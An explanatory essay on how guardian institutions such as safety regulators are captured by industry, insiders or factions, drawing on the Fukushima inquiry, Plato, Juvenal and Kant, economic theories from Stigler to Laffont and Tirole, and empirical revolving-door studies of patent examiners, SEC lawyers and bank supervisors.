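# How Guardian Institutions Are Captured, and Who Guards the Guardians

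## What guardian institutions are and why they need guarding

A guardian institution is a body whose job is to enforce a safeguard on behalf of people who cannot easily enforce it themselves. A safeguard is a rule or protection meant to prevent a serious harm, whoever holds power. Safety regulators, constitutional courts, anti-corruption agencies and palace guards are all guardians. The people they protect delegate enforcement because they lack the expertise or force to do it themselves, and for the same reason they often fail to notice when a guardian stops doing its job.

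Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was such a body. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the utility TEPCO, and three reactor cores were damaged. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an inquiry. After interviewing 1,167 people, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) found that NISA and TEPCO had both known the reactors needed structural reinforcement to meet newer guidelines. NISA left TEPCO to act on its own initiative and tacitly accepted a long delay. By the day of the earthquake, TEPCO had done none of the required work on Units 1 to 3, the three reactors then running. NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant, but NISA made no rule about it.

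Nobody with much reason to be strict was checking NISA, since Japan had left nuclear regulation to the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, the commission proposed that the Diet monitor the regulator with help from an independent panel of experts. The proposal is reasonable, but somebody then has to vouch for the Diet and its panel.

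### Capture and its lookalikes

A guardian institution is captured when a particular group causes a lasting shift in the institution's conduct, away from its mandate and towards the group's interest. In industry capture, the group is the firms or people the guardian exists to restrain. In insider capture, it is the guardian's own members or staff, who run the institution for themselves. In factional capture, it is a party, ruler or movement that uses the guardian against rivals. Most of the academic literature is about industry capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) also define capture in terms of the regulated industry, but they call this a convenient shorthand, since a labour union or a group of activists could also get a regulator to serve its interests.

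Real cases seldom involve only one kind of capture. The Fukushima commission described collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government, and Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission called NISA's relationship with the company "regulatory capture". But the commission's chairman also blamed a mindset in which an official's first duty was to defend his own organisation, if necessary ahead of public safety. That sounds more like insider capture, which TEPCO could benefit from without having created it.

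A guardian can also fail with nobody having captured it. Inspectors make honest mistakes. Over time these ought to scatter, some too lenient and some too strict, whereas capture leans steadily towards one beneficiary. Lack of resources is harder to tell apart from capture, because an agency with too few inspectors will miss violations and hardly ever invent them, so the firms come out ahead without lifting a finger. A shortage of knowledge has a similar effect. The same two editors, Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators of a complex industry must get specialised information from the firms. Their decisions can then look favourable to industry even while they are pursuing the public interest, and the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation at all. (If the firms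 had lobbied the legislature to keep the agency poor and ignorant, that would be capture after all, only one level up. Carpenter and Moss let their definition cover legislatures as well as agencies.)

Capture is hardest to distinguish from a lawful change of policy. American mine-safety enforcement tightens after accidents and later slackens, and critics have read the slack periods as proof that mining companies control their regulator. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes an alternative explanation from Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer's contribution to it. They argue that the agency responds to political change, so voters who elect a pro-business government get pro-business inspection. Christopher Carrigan makes a related argument about the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon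 oil spill. Investigators had documented bribery and lavish gifts at the agency. But Carrigan argues that its preference for energy production over caution had broad public support, and that it was following its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development. Its policy might have been much the same even if all its staff had been honest.

This line is even harder to draw for factional capture, because the winners of an election are entitled to change policy. A new government can legitimately loosen a mining rule by statute, but it has captured the inspectorate if it leaves the rule on the books and has inspectors apply it only to mines owned by its opponents.

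### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily, usually by noticing who gained from a decision and stopping there. Somebody gains from every regulation, so a search for winners always succeeds. They propose that anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be mistaken.
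2. Show that policy shifted away from the public interest, on that account, and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest acted, with intent, to get the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Wallach calls this "exceptionally demanding", mainly because the first step is to define the public interest, which people have argued about for as long as there have been democracies. One school would infer it from the repeated choices of voters and their representatives, and another would calculate it with welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between them and ask only that the accuser commit to a definition. Wallach thinks they are right to ask, because accusers often call an agency corrupt to avoid explaining what was wrong with its policy. Wallach objects that even Susan Webb Yackee, a contributor to the volume,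 infers capture from heavy and consistent business influence in her chapter on transport rules, without stating what the public good required. Her data therefore cannot distinguish a captured agency from one that accepted business's argument because it was better.

The third step is difficult for a more practical reason. People who pressure regulators do not usually leave records of it, and the records they do leave tend to prove less than they seem to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was about to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would adopt the railroads' view of things. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted for generations as evidence of capture, shows only that one man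 with a stake in the matter predicted it. Their best candidate for a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until Congress abolished it. Even there, they concede in a footnote that proof of the industry's part "remains elusive".

NISA meets the test for capture more clearly than most agencies. Hardly anyone disputes that a reactor should withstand a foreseeable tsunami, so the public interest is unusually easy to state. NISA's departure from that interest is on record, since it knew reinforcement work was necessary and did not insist on it. The industry's role is harder to establish. The commission described a nuclear industry that habitually resisted regulatory pressure and covered up small accidents, which is the kind of action the test requires. But Japanese governments had also badly wanted nuclear power since the oil shocks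 of the 1970s, and some of NISA's leniency may have come from that policy, without pressure from TEPCO. "Capture" still seems the right word, though probably for only part of what happened.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real capture, and accept this because they think false accusations are currently the more common error. That tradeoff is sensible for a historian deciding what to assert about a defunct agency, but it suits the designer of a guardian institution less well. Someone deciding whether to replace the inspectors at a reactor cannot wait for proof of intent, and will want to act on suspicion that would not satisfy a scholar.

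The designer also needs to know how bad the capture is. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, which leaves it worse off. In their notation, if a regulation brings benefits B at cost K, and capture takes away a further C, the capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above some minimum (zero, in the simplest case) and strong once it drops below. They suspect weak capture is fairly common and strong capture rare, so abolishing a captured regulator is usually the wrong response. This calculation is hard for a guardian against rare disasters, however. For years before 2011, the harm from NISA's leniency must have looked small, and an analyst estimating C from the record would have put it far too low.

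### Plato, Juvenal and Kant

The worry is much older than regulatory agencies. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and his companions design an ideal city protected by a class of guardians, and one companion, Glaucon, agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) Nobel lecture in economics, takes this line as a statement of Plato's optimism about rulers. The line is weak evidence for that, because Glaucon is responding to Socrates' remark that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and not know where on earth he is.

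A few pages later Socrates says that the most shameful thing that could happen to shepherds is for their own dogs to turn on the sheep like wolves, and that the city must take every precaution against its armed helpers doing the same. Education is the chief safeguard, but when Glaucon says that the guardians have surely had a good one, Socrates will not affirm it, and he adds other safeguards. The city tests future guardians from childhood with hardships, fears and pleasures, more carefully than men test gold in the fire, and rejects those who fail. Guardians may own no private property beyond the indispensable, and no house or storeroom that others cannot enter at will. They eat together, and they may not touch gold or silver. If they acquire land and money of their own, Socrates expects them to become the citizens' enemies and masters. This is a theory of insider capture, but unlike later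 writers, Plato seeks the remedy in the guardians themselves, through selection, upbringing and the removal of temptation, and puts no second body of guards over them.

Juvenal's *Satire 6*, the Roman poem that gave the problem its slogan, describes a different route. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and have her watched. "But who will ward the warders?" Juvenal asks, adding that the wife plans for this and "begins with them". The poem is a long and nasty tirade against women, but the mechanism is a serious one, and an industry that captures its regulator does the same thing on a larger scale. A longer version of the passage adds that the guards take sex as their bribe, and that their part in the affair keeps them quiet. A guard who has joined in cannot report the wife without reporting himself, so she need not go on bribing him.

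Kant comes closer than either the poet or the philosopher to saying that the problem has no solution at all. In the sixth thesis of *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he argues that a human being living among others will abuse his freedom unless a master forces him to obey a law that holds for everyone. But the master must also be human, and so needs a master too. Kant says this holds whether the master is one person or an elected group, because each of them will abuse his freedom if nobody above him has the power to enforce the law. The highest master would have to be "just in himself, and yet a man". Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, because nothing perfectly straight can be made from wood as crooked as mankind.

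This is the regress of guardians, in which every guardian seems to need another above it, without end. Kant rules out only a complete solution, though people sometimes read him as claiming more. He calls the problem the last that mankind will solve, after much experience and many failed attempts. His view leaves room for guardians that are good enough to be useful. Hurwicz thinks the chain can sometimes stop at people whose own ethics rule out corruption.

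### Why anyone wants a guardian that lasts for centuries

For most purposes, a guardian institution may only need to stay honest enough for one generation. If food inspectors become corrupt, a later government can replace them, though they will do some harm in the meantime. The argument for guardians that stay honest for longer concerns harms that nobody can undo, and it is based on simple arithmetic.

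Suppose a civilisation runs a 0.1% risk of irreversible catastrophe every year, independent of other years. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A risk that looks negligible in any one year therefore becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand.

The philosopher Toby Ord builds a strategy for humanity on this point in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *What is existential security?* collects the main passages. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a collapse or tyranny from which there is no recovery. He thinks it is not enough to lower this risk and then hold it steady. At a constant 1% per century (roughly a tenth of the risk in the example above), humanity would last another hundred centuries on average,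 which he puts at 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of surviving every century would be about 90%, because the risks would never add up to more than 10%. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have about the same chance of surviving just one century.

The same post adds, as Ord's passages do not, that a constant risk is tolerable if it is small enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. Either way, somebody has to reduce the risk and keep it low. Ord therefore calls for "lasting safeguards" and major changes to norms and institutions that go well beyond emergency work on the dangers of the next few decades.

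How long such safeguards need to last is debatable. Ord suggests that there may be a limited number of new man-made dangers, for example because technology reaches a ceiling, in which case some of the monitoring might one day become unnecessary. But a permanent ban on something that remains possible and tempting, such as building a weapon that could end civilisation, needs an enforcer that stays sound for as long as anyone could break the ban.

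The multiplication applies to the enforcer too. If a guardian has a 0.1% chance of capture each year and nobody can restore it afterwards, the chance that it is still doing its job after a thousand years is the same 37%. Repair would improve that chance, depending on how quickly somebody notices the capture and can act. But repair is difficult because founders who want a guardian to outlast hostile governments will make its members hard to dismiss and its rules hard to amend, and whoever captures it inherits those protections.

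## How an industry wins over its regulator: incentives and information

Industries often win over their regulators, even though the people a regulator protects nearly always outnumber the people it restrains. Millions of households buy electricity or live near a chemical works, while only a few companies sell the electricity or run the works. Economists have explained why the households often lose by asking what each person stands to gain from trying to influence the regulator, and later by asking who knows what.

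### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson gave the first part of the explanation in a 1965 book. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, restates it with an industry of two large firms that would both profit from a tax loophole. Each firm keeps half of whatever its lobbying wins, so lobbying can be profitable even if the other does nothing, and two firms can easily bargain over how to share the work. With ten firms, each keeps a tenth, and with a million beneficiaries, each gets a millionth whether or not they helped. A self-interested member of a very large group therefore won't contribute, even when the group would gain a fortune.

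Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson thinks they need "selective incentives", meaning rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. People who breathe the same air have no such incentives to organise.

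George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied the idea to regulators in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". The state can force people to do things, and a firm can profit from that power. Stigler thought most industries would rather have protection from new competitors than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938.

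Voters put up with this, on his account, because they have little reason to find out about it. A traveller who picks a train over a plane gets the train, so it is worth her while to compare them. A voter decides on hundreds of policies at once, and her vote will almost certainly not settle any of them. Meanwhile a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies. The industries pay for what they get in votes and resources, which can mean campaign money, jobs for party workers or legal business. (Stigler conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because anyone can hire a congressman's law firm, whereas a congressman who practised medicine would have to take bribes.)

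Stigler therefore saw no point in criticising regulators. Economists often criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads, which he compared to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the railroads.

### Peltzman's correction

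Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, put the theory into mathematical form in 1976 and reached a milder conclusion. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Peltzman's regulator faces demands from consumers as well as firms, and looks for the policy that wins the most political support overall. This regulator will not give the industry everything it wants. The first small price rise may please the firms a great deal and annoy few consumers, but each further rise loses more goodwill among consumers than the last, until another would lose more support than it gains.

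Peltzman's second correction, in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, may matter more. Industries often fight the creation of a regulator, as American business fought the labour reforms of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. They gain influence after the regulator exists and they have learned how to deal with it, and by then they may want to keep it. In 1971 Peltzman sat on a White House committee that wanted to let trucks and railroads compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, called the committee in and told it that most members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and that the plan had to die. It did. By 1975 inflation had taken off and the government had begun paying for the losses of a bankrupt railroad, so the old arrangement was no longer affordable and the truckers' lobby could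 not protect it. Ford, now president, relaunched the reform that year, and Congress enacted all of it within five years.

### The firm, the agency and the legislature

Stigler had treated legislators and regulators more or less as one seller of favours. That leaves out a question that matters a good deal for guardians: how does an agency get away with favouring a firm when the legislature above it could overrule the decision? Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, answer that the legislature depends on the agency for its information. They model a regulated monopoly like this:

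1. The firm has either a low-cost or a high-cost technology, and knows which. Its managers can also cut costs by working harder, which they dislike. The legislature sees what the firm spends, but cannot tell good technology from hard work.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of the firm's technology and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof, but it cannot forge any.
3. The legislature fixes what it will pay the firm and the agency, depending on what the agency reports.
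4. The firm may offer the agency a reward for silence. The agency then either reports its proof or says that it found nothing.

The agency's silence is valuable to a low-cost firm because it lets the firm pass for a high-cost one. Suppose that cutting the cost of each unit by *e* dollars takes effort worth *e*²/2 million dollars to the managers. The legislature asks a high-cost firm to cut $6 a unit and pays it $18 million for that effort. A low-cost firm, whose unit cost starts $2 lower, can reach the same level by cutting only $4, which takes $8 million of effort. If nobody finds out, it collects the $18 million and keeps the $10 million difference, which economists call an information rent. A truthful report would eliminate that rent, so the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm. The firm has no reason to pay for silence if it really is high-cost, since it earns no rent either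 way, or if the agency found nothing to report.

The firm cannot simply move $10 million into an official's pocket, however. Cash is illegal and risky, a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host, and an official who believes in his job will want more before he betrays it. Laffont and Tirole put all this into a transfer cost, λ. To give the agency a benefit worth one dollar, the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars. If the legislature pays the agency an extra amount *w* for reporting proof of low costs, the firm has to make up that *w* to buy silence. It will not bother if

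(1 + λ) × *w* ≥ the firm's stake.

If the firm has $10 million at stake and the transfer cost is 1, each dollar of favours costs the firm two dollars, so the legislature can keep the agency honest with $5 million of extra pay. If the transfer cost is 4, $2 million is enough. If the transfer cost is zero, the legislature would have to pay the agency the full $10 million that the report saves.

In the model's solution, nobody takes a bribe, because the legislature always sets the extra pay high enough to prevent it. Laffont and Tirole call visible collusion the tip of the iceberg. They think capture does more harm through the clumsy rules that legislatures adopt to prevent it, so the threat of collusion could hurt even a country with no regulatory scandals.

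### Three ways to keep the agency honest

A legislature can satisfy the condition by raising the agency's pay for reporting, raising the transfer cost or lowering the stake, but each option has a drawback.

Extra pay has to come out of taxes, and taxes discourage useful activity. Laffont and Tirole put that loss at roughly 30 cents per dollar raised in the United States, so a $5 million bonus wastes about $1.5 million, while the $5 million itself only changes hands. The assumption that inspectors cannot forge evidence is probably a bigger problem. If they can exaggerate, a bonus for bad news will lead them to give the legislature some false reports.

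A legislature can raise the transfer cost of favours by passing ethics laws, protecting whistleblowers or restricting the jobs that officials take later. Laffont and Tirole find that society is better off the higher this cost is. But they note that conflict-of-interest laws are very hard to enforce against people who are discreet, and that job restrictions keep scarce expertise out of the industry.

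The legislature can lower the stake by changing the rules so that less depends on the report. In the example, it could ask a high-cost firm to cut $4 a unit instead of $6, and pay it $8 million for the effort. A low-cost firm could match that with $2 million of effort, so its rent falls from $10 million to $6 million, and at a transfer cost of 1 the agency's extra pay falls from $5 million to $3 million. The drawback is that a firm that really has high costs now makes less effort to cut them. If it makes six million units, it spends another $12 million on production to save $10 million of effort, which wastes $2 million. Laffont and Tirole show that the legislature should still accept some waste of this kind whenever the firm can reward silence.

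A safety regulator could similarly reduce owners' incentive to win over its surveyors by setting one sea-wall height for every nuclear plant on a coast, whatever the surveyors think of each site. Owners would gain nothing from a favorable survey, but those with safer plants would pay for walls they don't need.

### When opponents both want silence

Laffont and Tirole show that pressure from a strong environmental group can add to pressure from a strong polluter, rather than offset it as Peltzman's account would predict. If a firm's output pollutes, people living nearby want it to produce less. When the legislature is unsure about the firm's technology, it settles for weaker cost-cutting, so a high-cost firm's costs stay high and it produces less. The residents therefore don't want the legislature to find out that a firm is high-cost, while the firm doesn't want it to find out that it is low-cost.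 Because they want the agency to stay silent in different cases, they never bid against each other, and the legislature has to pay the agency to report honestly in both. If silence spares the residents $3 million of harm and their transfer cost is 2, the agency needs $1 million for reporting high costs, on top of the $5 million for reporting low ones.

Better-organised residents make the polluter richer. To reduce the residents' stake, the legislature lets a firm of unknown technology produce more. Cost-cutting is more valuable at higher output, so the legislature also demands more cost-cutting, which raises the rent of a low-cost firm that passes as a high-cost one.

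The result holds only if the legislature cannot do without the firm, since pressure from residents may well hurt a firm that could be shut down. It also depends on what the residents want. Residents who want cleaner equipment at a given level of output benefit from a well-informed legislature and have no reason to buy silence. Laffont and Tirole also concede that a group that gathers its own information may do good simply by checking on the agency. Anyone who wants to balance an industry with a rival lobby should therefore first ask whether that lobby gains when the truth comes out.

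### What a firm can offer

Cash bribes are only one form of reward, and Laffont and Tirole think them uncommon. A firm can also offer officials jobs after they leave the agency, befriend them, or spare them trouble by not criticising the agency in public. Or it can work through politicians with power over the agency, who care about campaign money and the votes of the firm's workers, shareholders and suppliers. *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the theory by Dal Bó (2006), also covers models of coercive pressure. A threat may take the fewest resources of any of these tools, since the firm uses them only if it has to carry out the threat.

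A later job may seem a poor substitute for a bribe, because the firm could break its promise once it has the favourable decision. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that jobs can actually work better. In their model a firm wants approval for one product after another, and each time a new expert checks whether the product is dangerous. The expert can conceal evidence of danger but cannot invent it. Everyone can see whom the firm hires, so each time it rewards a lenient expert, the next one learns that leniency pays. A secret bribe teaches the next expert nothing. Nobody even has to make an agreement that a whistleblower could expose, provided that the firm expects to be around long enough to care about its reputation. (Actual studies of officials who moved to industry have found signs of extra diligence as well as leniency.)

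A long-lived firm can offer experts such a good salary that the government would need expensive bonuses to outbid it. Banning experts from later working for the firm avoids that expense, but it wastes expertise and forces the agency to pay more to recruit anyone. De Chiara and Schwarz propose a conditional ban, under which experts may join the firm only if they reported evidence of danger. This rule also shuts out honest experts who reported nothing because there was no danger to find. A firm that influences how safe its products are might even invest too little in safety so that more experts find danger and qualify to be hired. And when a government blocks either jobs or bribes, firms may switch to the other.

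### Capture without payment

All these accounts assume that the official knows he is favouring the firm. The law professor James Kwak thinks this assumption poorly fits American bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, because many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook without being paid to. He argues that this happens because people trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and avoid disappointing those they meet socially. When staff of a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, one of the bank's executives introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's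 regulator.

Kwak supports the mechanisms with experiments. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Players in a bargaining game made better offers to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. These results make it plausible that a bank examiner would give a brilliant and well-paid banker the benefit of the doubt, but they don't measure how often examiners do so or how much it changes policy. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) completely concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, since any regulatory decision has several possible causes.

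Kwak told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that cultural capture is most likely when people admire an industry, when its work is highly technical, and when no organised interest opposes it. Finance in the early 2000s met all three conditions. Coal mining does not meet the first, and environmental regulators often join their agencies to protect the environment, which gives them a group other than the industry to identify with.

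Not all of this is capture in the strict sense, because the Carpenter and Moss test requires the industry to have caused the shift on purpose. Regulators can be impressed by Wall Street without any effort on its part. When such a shift does happen, it weakens the remedies for bought silence. Extra pay for reporting bad news achieves little if the official doesn't recognise the news as bad. A fixed rule still helps, because it gives officials less room to act on their sympathies.

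### Did Stigler overstate his case?

Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler overstated his case. Businesses regularly oppose costly rules and often lose. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the very barriers to competition that he said industries secure through regulation. It also imposed environmental rules that industry had fought. Carrigan and Coglianese add that officials have motives besides private gain, including belief in their agency's mission.

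They are equally critical of his evidence. Stigler had found that in the early 1930s, American states with longer railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks. He took this as a sign of railroad influence, because trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. But hauls may be longer simply because a state is thinly populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. His other test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and architects, gave results that Stigler himself called "not robust".

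Carrigan and Coglianese defend Stigler by pointing out that he denied that every large industry can get what it wants, and that his own example set railroads against truckers. That is fair, but "as a rule" is still too strong for what he showed. A good part of the claim does hold if we follow Peltzman in distinguishing between creating a regulator and running it. Business tends to lose when a scandal or crisis has the public's attention, and Olson's logic applies most strongly after that attention has gone. In early 2011, when agencies were writing the detailed rules for the 2010 financial reforms, the chairman of the commission that regulates derivatives said it had held 475 meetings in five months. According to Kwak, he estimated that more than 90 percent of them were with large institutions or corporations. These meetings don't prove capture, and the companies may have had useful things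 to say, but hardly anyone else was there to tell the commission when they were wrong.

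## What the evidence shows about captured regulators

A count of meetings shows who had access to a regulator, but not whether officials did anyone a favour. To find that out, a researcher has to look at individual decisions and work out what a disinterested official would have decided. Few agencies keep records good enough for that. Many of the careful studies therefore concern the "revolving door", the movement of staff between agencies and the industries they regulate, because job changes are usually easier to trace publicly than quiet favours.

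### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. After two years, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000. Many then leave for law firms that file applications for inventors, where a former examiner with a law degree can start at up to $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million applications to the examiners who ruled on them, and the examiners to the firms that later hired them. Examiners see these firms rather than the inventors they represent. When the office wrote about Google's application to patent its search algorithm, the cover sheet named the examiner and the law firm but not Google.

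Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to law firms that later hired them than to firms that did not, a gap of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Examiners had little chance to pick easy applications from firms they liked, because the patent office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random. Some examiners may be generous to everyone, and some law firms may file unusually strong applications, so Tabakovic and Wollmann compare each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners. The gap is 8.5 points after both comparisons.

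The harder possibility is that an examiner simply thinks well of one firm, and so approves its applications and later goes to work there. Three further tests bear on this:

- **Nearby firms.** An examiner who hopes to work in Chicago cannot know which Chicago firm will have an opening, so she has a reason to be kind to all of them. Leaving out the firm that did the hiring, examiners granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer.
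- **Hiring booms.** In years of weak private job growth, the gap in favour of future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points. In strong years it averaged 16. An examiner's opinion of a firm has no obvious reason to follow the business cycle, but the value of pleasing it does.
- **Old colleges.** Examiners tend to take jobs near where they studied, and they chose their colleges before they had seen a single application. Those who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old college. Those who stayed at the office did not.

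If examiners were applying a lower standard, the extra patents should be worse, and they seem to be. Patents granted to a future employer drew 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality. They were also broader. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualifying language to a patent's shortest independent claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for future employers. The lower citation counts are also evidence against the idea that examiners discover good firms through their excellent applications, since excellent applications should attract more citations.

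The college test is weaker than it looks because it doesn't quite rule out nostalgia. Examiners who leave to work near their old college may always have been more attached to the place than those who stay. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a similar pattern among credit analysts, who gave higher ratings to municipal bonds from their home state if they had moved away from it. The researchers attributed this to fond memories. But nostalgia would not explain why the effect among examiners doubles when law firms are hiring, and favour-seeking probably explains most of it.

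This may not be capture in the strict sense. Tabakovic and Wollmann found no agreements and think none were necessary, because people avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job. Their data show what examiners did, but the Carpenter and Moss test also requires evidence of what the industry did, and hiring people with useful experience is weak evidence of a plot. Such hiring could still teach later examiners that leniency is rewarded, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. The study doesn't establish that banning these jobs would help. Except for those granted to future or prospective employers, patents from examiners who later left drew 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, so the prospect of a better job may attract better people or make them work harder.

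The effect may not be as large at other agencies. Patent examiners make their decisions alone, and their supervisors mostly rubber-stamp them. An official who wanted to go easy on a reactor's operator would have to get the decision past many more colleagues.

### When toughness gets the job

In a rival theory of the revolving door, the prospect of a private job makes officials stricter. A law firm that defends companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, wants recruits who know how the SEC builds a case. An SEC lawyer can best show that knowledge by winning cases.

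deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the theory on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. When their cases involved damages, the damages were larger than in other lawyers' cases. The pattern was clearest among lawyers who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC. A move from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on that measure went with 28% more in damages, and with a 7.4% greater likelihood that the SEC had charged the chief executive personally.

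The study also found some signs of leniency. On a few measures, lawyers bound for these specialist firms got weaker results if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm employed many SEC alumni. A larger problem is that the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated and let go. A lawyer's safest way to please a future employer would be never to file the case, and the study would not detect this. An indirect test using cases with heavy press coverage, which a lawyer has less freedom to drop, showed no difference.

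Evidence from banking also favours the rival theory, though less directly. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks were hiring them as a reward for leniency. Lucca and colleagues prefer to explain this by "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn complicated rules at public expense and then sell the knowledge. That would also be a problem, because such officials benefit when the rules get more complicated. But the test is crude, as they admit. Stricter enforcement makes banks need people who understand it, so they might hire more supervisors even if they were also rewarding a few for favours.

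*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), the best-designed banking study, shows that a regulator can be consistently lenient for reasons unrelated to jobs. It compares federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months, so neither chooses when to examine a bank. Federal supervisors downgraded a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

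State supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about how a crackdown would affect borrowers and jobs. State supervisors also had less money and less skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as an explanation. An earlier draft of their paper had listed capture by industry among the explanations, so even careful researchers with unusually good data can change their minds about why a regulator is lenient after establishing that it is.

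These results conflict with the patent study less than they seem to. The SEC study mostly measures how tough a lawyer was in general, while the patent study isolates how an examiner treated one firm. An official can be good at the job and still go easy on the firm she hopes to join. The patent data show this combination, and so does a study of credit analysts by Elisabeth Kempf, which Chicago Booth also describes. Analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their peers overall but less accurate about the banks that hired them, though the second finding rests on few ratings. An agency that checks only its officials' average performance would miss this problem.

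### Studies since 2023

Newer work has found better ways to observe the incentive itself. American law restricts what federal employees can do after leaving government, but some restrictions apply only above a certain base salary, so an official who wants to keep her options open has a reason to stay below it. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studied payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just under the threshold. The SEC was exempt from these restrictions until 2013, and according to ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), its salaries began to bunch under the threshold only in 2014.

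*A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) summarises the 2025 version of the study. That version estimates that, in agencies with broad powers, weak political supervision and frequent dealings with high-paying industries, 49% of regulators respond to the incentive and give up 7.4% of their potential pay. It also links the revolving door to fewer enforcement actions and less costly rules.

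Federal prosecutors are a useful comparison for the SEC's lawyers. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) follows 1,053 prosecutors through 1,588 corporate cases since 2001. Those who later went into private practice gave companies a lenient outcome in 37% of cases, compared with 30% for the others, and the difference was clearest when a large law firm represented the company. A lenient outcome means the case ended without a guilty plea or a trial, most distinctively through an agreement not to prosecute. DeHaan and colleagues could not observe such decisions to hold back at the SEC, which may be why the two studies disagree. But offices don't assign prosecutors to cases at random, and Miller and Curry make no causal claim.

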